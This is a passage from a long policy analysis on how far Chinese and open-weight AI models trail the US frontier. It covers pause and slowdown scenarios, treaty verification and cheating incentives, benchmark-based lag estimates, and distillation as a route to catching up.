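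Twelve months may be too long. With Epoch AI's average lag of four months, a 12-month catch-up time would require followers to get 94% of their progress from the leader. That share seems too high, since even Anthropic grants that Chinese researchers are excellent. Gan's full model matches a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time only if the follower's research output is no more than 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. But Rhodium Group expects China to have about a sixth of American compute in 2027. In Gan's results, a follower with roughly that much compute and a six-month lag gets 41% of its progress from the leader and catches up in 7.6 months.

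The simple formula also gives the time a follower needs to catch up if the leader pauses. With a four-month lag, a follower that gets 80% of its progress from the leader needs eight months. One that gets half needs 5.5 months, and one that gets nothing needs four. A six-month American pause would preserve the lead in the first case and lose it in the other two.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

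A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. If the leader advances by v points a month, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ.

The two followers from the opening section each start 6 points behind a leader that normally gains 1 point a month. If the leader slows to half speed, Follower A, which does all its own research, closes the gap by half a point a month and catches up after a year. Follower B gains only 0.2 points a month through its own research, so the leader's lead over B shrinks towards 2.25 points but never disappears. After two years at half speed, the leader is a year behind where it would have been but still ahead of B.

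Amodei says that coordinated pacing could gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That is realistic if Chinese developers resemble follower B, but not if they resemble follower A. Even against B, the leader could stop completely for 12 months at the start before B caught up, but for only about seven months after two years at half speed.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay in a slowdown to come late, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Its preferred method is the limit on monthly risk. Gan simulated policies like these, assuming that a follower keeps racing and learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. Gan also assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader's own development at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

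| American policy | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with more safety research | 29% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% |

The last two policies make things worse because they slow the leader near the end, which lets a less careful follower build a very capable model and catch up. The AI Futures Project partly addresses this because it would relax the limit if China sped up, whereas Gan's limit stays fixed.

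The figures are illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the 12-month pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%, because the follower still has to complete its own dangerous development afterwards. A pause by one country is therefore much more attractive to someone who thinks the winner could protect everyone.

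### Both countries stop

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown will probably require international coordination. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more compatible with the United States acting alone. Part of their disagreement is about how long safety research will take, and better estimates of China's speed would not resolve that part.

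*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban or limit dangerous research. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks, including human extinction.

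The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which it presents as a story about a future where superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Gan's summary, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. They declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and make research transparent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people need to avoid AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

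Supporters say inspectors could check such a deal. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The summary also says a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but during a pause the covert project only has to pass the level at which they stopped.

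### Why the pause gets harder to police

If both countries keep to the deal, neither improves its models and the capability gap stays the same. But both may go on installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, this doubles the speed of research once a year at a given level of capability. A follower that secretly restarts later in the pause therefore catches up sooner:

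| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch the paused leader |
|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. A treaty with a single detection deadline could therefore become unsafe even if neither side broke it.

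Gan uses game theory to ask whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts and the race resumes. A government will keep to the deal if the prospect of a renewed race outweighs the benefit of cheating undetected. With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating. But the time available for detection shrinks. Inspectors could take an average of 31 months to find a secret programme at the start of the pause, and only 15 months after two years.

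Faster detection costs more, and neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the deal. In Gan's main example, the governments reach that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months. The payoffs and costs are invented, so these figures are not forecasts. The conclusion that monitoring must become faster as compute grows is more reliable.

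Plan A's pause would last five years. It would be more likely to survive if both countries committed to the same amount of safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends Gan's limit to 25.5 months. A more direct solution is to stop the build-up of compute, since catch-up time in the model shrinks only because compute grows. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" for very fast progress once a deal ends. The summary of the Kokotajlo interview describes a remedy in which new chips don't survive a collapse of the deal. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both could build these centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. That could work in theory, but governments would have to let a rival destroy some of their most valuable infrastructure.

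The threat to restart is harder to believe when a race would be very dangerous. This is awkward for advocates of a treaty, because that danger is their main reason for wanting one. Suppose a race would lead to catastrophe 80% of the time, as in Gan's simulations. At first, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to join the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

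Cheating may also be less tempting than Gan assumes. He treats the leader as losing its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. Yet in his simulation, a leader that waits out a three-year pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile for the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example for military purposes.

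### Can export controls help to get a deal?

Export controls could support a pause by giving the United States more time to stop or to respond to cheating, and by giving China a reason to negotiate.

Gan compares several ways to lengthen the 12-month catch-up time. To represent chip controls, Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, which adds 1.3 months, or cuts the speed of its own research by a quarter, which adds 1.5. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of the leader's methods, adds 2.9 months. If the goal is to allow a longer pause, stopping theft and distillation therefore looks at least as important as restricting chips.

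The model leaves out costs, so the comparison doesn't show which policy is better value. Halving diffusion might be much harder than halving the growth of research capacity. The result also depends on the assumption that the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research, blocking diffusion achieves little and restricting chips matters more.

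The second argument is about bargaining. Some supporters of controls say that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. They conclude that the United States should keep its advantage until a deal is ready and give it up as part of the deal, as a country would with weapons in an arms treaty. They add that the controls have already done diplomatic damage, and that lifting them early would restore little trust.

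The reply is that a country held behind will not sign an agreement to pause. A pause that preserves the gap would require China to accept second place, which its leaders have strong historical reasons to refuse. Export controls also make them more suspicious of American intentions. A larger lead could make Washington less willing to compromise too, since it would have more to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

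Gan's model gives some support to each side. A wider capability lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But if the leader also expects a larger share of control over the future, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating. Raising that expected share from 50% to 55% brings the limit of the agreement forward from 18.9 months to 10.8, and raising it to 60% brings the limit forward to 2.9. The model assumes that a pause preserves the same unequal shares, so the prospect of losing a race does not by itself make the follower more willing to sign. China would need to gain something from the deal that it could not get by racing.

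Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China kept racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. But the pause would use up the American lead during the talks. The 1972 agreement took two and a half years to negotiate, while even on the optimistic estimate, China would catch up in only a year. The plan therefore needs a sign of Chinese restraint well before a full treaty.

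Washington could also offer to lift chip controls. That would give China a reason to sign, but the extra compute would also help a secret Chinese programme catch up sooner. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up so quickly that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two governments would not pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost. Washington could safely offer the chips only if monitoring became much cheaper or the new chips went into data centres that inspectors could watch.

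## How far behind open and Chinese models are, by different measures

A six-month American pause could succeed if Chinese developers trail by eight months but fail if they trail by four. Published estimates for 2026 range from about five weeks to ten months, mostly because people chose different tests and counted from different dates.

### General capability

Epoch AI's four-month figure uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A plain average would mislead, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *a* for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores:

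expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how sharply scores rise as models improve.

Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the best open-weight model available and the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because the open model only has to beat the older leader in 5% of random resamplings of the test scores. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag grows from four months to six.

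In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points. That estimate averaged the lag over nearly three years, while the newer one covers five months, so the rise from three to four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

The most recent measurement, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses another combined score, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score to the release of the weights.

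| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI averages the lag over all days, which lengthens its estimate relative to Raschka's release-day figures, but its lenient matching rule shortens the estimate.

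Most other estimates of the lag fall between three and six months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, estimates 4.4 months in *The state of open source AI* (2026). It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. On Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives four to eight months, based on outside data.

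*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates an open-weight model that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June. CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the main Artificial Analysis index, matched the same model to GPT-5.4, and got a lag of 3.4 months. The choice of tests alone nearly doubles the estimated lag.

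### Public and private tests

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. The model learns a real skill this way, but it may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more of this, because their models tend to do worse on private tests, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too short as a result.

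CAISI's scores show what the difference can look like:

| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% |

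Scores on the science and mathematics tests are already near the maximum, so these tests could not show a large difference even if one existed. The two software tests are more informative. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of three to nine weeks. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which had come out more than four months earlier.

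The pattern holds more widely. As measured in spring 2026, open models took 8–10 months to match scores that closed models had reached first across eight private benchmarks, and 4–6 months across nine public ones.

Private tests have biases too, and some of these make open models look worse than they are. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often run its model through another hosting company. Small errors in that company's set-up can lower the model's scores. Some closed developers have also had access to material from supposedly private tests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Poor hosting therefore probably doesn't explain the PortBench result, although it may explain part of the 8–10 months.

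### Cyber capabilities

The British estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Both ends of the range are results for one model, GLM-5.2, on different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, it matched the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran it in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI has only a few such simulations, so it gives this result less weight.

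AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. But it warned that GLM-5.2's results don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Kimi K3 had not repeated it by July. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

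Open models can also be level with the frontier at one part of hacking and well behind at another. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, among the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. A model can therefore rank high despite a large gap in scores.

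Epoch AI also has a separate index for cyber capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the lag of "today's best open-weight model". If that lag is measured from October, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when Z.ai announced it in August, close to AISI's result for short tasks.

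These comparisons mostly give each model the same amount of text to work with, not the same amount of money. At list prices, one full run of AISI's simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with an open model, so the lag may be shorter when spending is equal.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

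The shortest estimates come from comparing a single pair of models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, averaged scores on four tests of coding, web research and office work. The open-weight model Kimi K3 had a higher average than Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the best public models, which had come out 37 days earlier.

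Anthropic had the capability long before the public did, though. Cloutier and colleagues assume that training of Mythos, the family to which Fable belongs, ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable's release. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February. The lag therefore depends heavily on where the clock starts:

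| Start of the clock | Days until Moonshot announced K3 | Days until it published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed end of Mythos training, mid-February | 151 | 162 |
| Internal use at Anthropic, 24 February | 142 | 153 |
| Mythos Preview goes to selected partners, 7 April | 100 | 111 |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 37 | 48 |

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are not identical, so the earlier dates are only approximate starting points for Fable's capabilities. Each start date suits a different purpose. Someone choosing a model cares about public release. A hospital hoping that others will repair its software before attackers catch up might count from 7 April, when defenders first got access. Someone comparing the two companies' research should count from the end of training, but they would also need the date Moonshot finished training K3, which is unknown.

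The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. On the main Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that K3 lagged by 1.2–1.6 months. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4–5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. It did worse on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot's announcement compared models on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested cyber capabilities or very long documents. Fable 5 still won most of them, though K3 beat it on 12.

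Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. Part of the reason is the software around it, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, rather than the model itself. They also think the benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work, especially public ones that developers can practise for.

People don't always prefer closed models for daily use. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple, and because nobody could withdraw it. People choose models for many reasons, so a preference for open or closed models doesn't prove which are more capable.

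### What unreleased models do to the figures

All of the standard indexes compare public models. If leaders keep finished models to themselves for longer than followers do, the lag between developers is longer than the lag between releases:

lag between developers = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If Moonshot waited 30 days after finishing K3 to announce it, and the assumed training date for Fable is right, K3's lag would be 37 + 114 − 30 = 121 days, or about four months.

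OpenAI also held GPT-4 before releasing it, for 218 days after training finished, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A constant delay makes every lag measured from release dates too short by the same amount, but it doesn't create a false trend. If leaders now hold models for less time than OpenAI held GPT-4, the lag between developers has shrunk faster than it appears from release dates. If the restrictions of 2026 make them hold models for longer, some of the apparent catching up isn't real.

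In July, scaling01 argued that the leading labs were holding back much better models. He presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and wrote that nobody would have talked about China catching up if those models had been public. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and on Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it 64 days later. If Fable 5.1 was already finished when K3 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro took at least 111 days from then to match it. So scaling01 may have been right about the unreleased models, but on this measure they kept the leaders ahead by only a few months.

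### Looking backward and looking forward

Most published figures are calendar lags, which measure how long ago a leading model reached the same level, not how far the leader has advanced since. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and is 93 days behind because Fable 5.1 reached that level 93 days earlier. The current leader, Fable 5.2, scores 368, but the lag would still be 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 400 or had never existed.

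A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It is closer to the adaptation buffer but requires a forecast. When K3 came out, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI and that the trend for Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The trend for Moonshot's models alone gave a lag of a little under nine months. Both forecasts are about twice K3's backward lag of 4.4–5.3 months.

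Chinese models may have beaten that forecast. In November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. scaling01 puts Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. But K3 did worse on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis indexes, and K3.1 Pro might too. Passing Fable 5 on a general index also doesn't show that K3.1 Pro can match Mythos Preview at cyberattacks.

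The capability gap is a useful check because it widens as soon as the leader jumps ahead. Mozilla put it at 5 ECI points on 1 September, less than Epoch AI's average of 8. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. Fable 5.1 had scored 166. If K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, as it does on the Progress Index, the gap is back to 8 points.

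### Shrinking, steady or growing?

Cloutier and colleagues report that the lag is shrinking quickly. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each era.

- Early scaling: Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after its launch.
- Reasoning: an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
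- Agents: Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, after 4.8 months.

The time open models take to catch up roughly halves in each era, but the last halving depends on which model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Counting from GPT-5.2, the lag fell by less than a third between the second and third eras. There are also only three eras to compare.

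A follower that matches the first model of an era can still be behind the frontier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored about 7 points higher on the ECI. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a leading model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the one before. When the frontier moves faster, a follower can take less time to reach each old model without getting any closer to the newest one.

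*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how much the measured lag depends on the index. On the main Artificial Analysis index, open models' lag had been falling since summer 2024, and a linear trend reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take that forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate measures had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

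On private benchmarks, the lag has grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, but this trend also depends on the starting point. R1 was unusually strong, so almost any later period looks worse by comparison. Its predecessor, DeepSeek V3, came out less than a month earlier and was nearly ten months behind in yaroslavvb's analysis, so the lag has shrunk if measured from V3. He warns that the index uses today's hard tests, which makes scores for the oldest and weakest models unreliable.

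Analysts also have to choose which date to plot each lag at. R1 reached the level of o1-preview after 130 days, and that lag can be plotted at September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or at January 2025, when R1 did. With so few major releases, moving the points by several months can change the shape of a trend.

The evidence suggests that the lag on broad public tests has stayed at roughly three to six months for about two years. It has shrunk for coding agents and cyber capabilities, and may have grown on private tests. These trends can all be real because each concerns a different set of skills.

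### Open models and Chinese models

Many writers use the open lag and the Chinese lag interchangeably. In 2026 they were nearly the same, because the best Chinese models were also the best open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data from May, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, offered only as a hosted service, scored 149.1.

The leading open model has not always beenChinese, and that could change again. In July 2024 it was Meta's Llama 3.1. Chinese developers also don't always give everyone access at once. Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, and Axios reports that Z.ai planned to give selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, open models would fall further behind, while the lag of Chinese models would stay the same.

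Without Chinese models, people who rely on downloadable weights would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three, according to a rough estimate based on Amazon's Ergo. Ergo was the best American open-weight model on 3 December, and Raschka found it 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chip controls are meant to affect how far behind Chinese models are, while a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how far behind open models are.

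### The range for each group and capability

These ranges count from public release to public release:

| Models and capability | Lag the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general capability | 3–6 months |
| Best open-weight models, private tests | 6–10 months |
| Best open-weight models, finding software flaws | Little or none, by Z.ai's own figures |
| Best open-weight models, cyber capabilities overall | 4–7 months |
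| Best open-weight models, visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months, from one test |
| Best American open-weight model, general capability | About 6 months, from one model on one index |
| Best Chinese models, general capability | 3–6 months, sometimes days or weeks less than the open lag |

The lower end of the range for private tests allows for some models having been hosted poorly. The estimated lag for cyber may be too short for building exploits and carrying out long attacks. Open models had not matched the April 2026 jump in those skills when the British and American institutes tested K3. To compare when developers first had a capability, we might add up to about four months to any row, then subtract the time the follower held back its own model.

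The table has no row for biology, the field where Amodei fears open weights most. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but did not check whether the answers were accurate. AISI says its cyber results can't be used to judge other capabilities. A four-month lag on a general index is therefore poor evidence of how long an open-weight model would take to match the frontier at helping someone make a biological weapon.

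## What lets followers catch up, and whether AI-run research will widen the gap

Followers A and B in the opening section had the same lag but needed different amounts of time to catch up, because A did its own research and B learned from the leader. For the same reason, chip controls would slow A more, while cutting off access to the leader's models would slow B more. Knowing why a follower lags is therefore more useful for predicting a policy's effect than knowing how far behind it is.

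Followers have four main ways to make progress:

| Route | What could slow it | What happens if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| Original research | Fewer chips for experiments, loss of researchers | It continues |
| Copying published or leaked ideas | Secrecy, fewer staff moving between companies | It continues until the follower has absorbed what the leader knew |
| Distillation | Blocking accounts, withholding the best models | It can bring the follower close to the leader's level but not past it |
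| More compute | Chip controls and their enforcement | It continues |

Anson Ho assessed these routes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). He begins by noting that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are not among China's biggest technology companies, so the gap is probably smaller for Alibaba or ByteDance.

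Ho then asks whether each route helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. A new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

### Original research

A shortage of chips can make researchers inventive. DeepSeek developed several well-known methods for saving compute. A developer whose training runs are small also loses less when a risky idea fails. But Ho doubts that this makes followers faster at finding new methods. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with ten times as much can test many more ideas. Some methods, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more compute at larger scale.

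The richer companies can pay more for talent too. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Most of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Ho concludes that original research probably favours the leaders.

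### Copying ideas

Ideas spread when researchers publish, talk or change jobs, and sometimes developers can reproduce a result just from knowing that it's possible. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the o1 figure is speculative. Ho heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

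Academics also came close to copying the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before its full description was public. Their version scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, and used about half the compute. The full open equivalent mentioned in the section on licensing took much longer, about two years.

Ho nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply take finished recipes from others. Leaders also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their weights and methods.

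This last point is weaker than it looks, because a follower who starts out knowing less than the leader will still learn more when each can read everything the other publishes. Leaders' growing secrecy is a better reason to expect copying to become less important.

### Distillation

Of the routes to catching up, distillation most clearly helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. In Ho's best-documented example, DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time. The three tests cover competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

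| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much ability survives distillation depends on the test. The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but does little better on GPQA Diamond than the 25% it would get by guessing. Ho estimates that distillation cut the training compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond. Judging by MATH alone would therefore understate how much compute followers need.

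Distillation seems to save less across a broader range of skills. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models, which he assumes were distilled from larger ones, provide similar evidence. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

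Distillation doesn't require much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens, to train the models in the table. But distillation can't replace all of a follower's own training. To reason well in many settings, a model has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes compute and a large supply of practice tasks.

Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, but he calls this guess "weak" and the evidence patchy and in places "shoddy". One of his examples measures savings in data and another measures savings in model size, and neither converts easily into compute.

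His guess fits the measured lags. If methods improve fourfold a year and compute triples, the formula from the section on chip controls gives a lag of about 11 months for a follower with a tenfold disadvantage in compute. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three to six, the disadvantage falls to between 1.7 and 3.3, and the lag to between two and a half and six months. Most estimates of the lag in general capability are between three and six months.

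Anthropic's case for chip controls depends on the claim that distillation explains much of how Chinese developers keep up. This result gives that claim some support, but the inputs are too rough to confirm it, and smuggled chips could produce the same result. On the same figures, ending distillation completely would eventually lengthen the lag to 11 months, just short of the 12–24 months Anthropic hopes for.

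### More compute

Ho thinks compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. He guesses that the overall compute difference between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. By the formula above, a constant compute ratio gives a constant lag, and each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months to the lag.

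The difference in training compute has grown somewhat, but Ho doesn't put much weight on this, because the models with the most training compute are often not the best. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years because of export controls and China's difficulties in making its own chips, but he is much less sure about what happens after that.

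### How much Chinese progress is distillation?

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. Ho calculates that, at 10,000 tokens each, these would total 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

The US government has taken up the complaint. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu and warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial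 scale.

Distillation is legal and common in many countries, including the United States, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. The dispute is therefore partly about how Chinese companies get these outputs and partly about how much the outputs have helped them.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation, or training one model on another's output, has moved from universities into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a large Qwen model. Researchers at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, used GPT-4 and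 GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to use American models.

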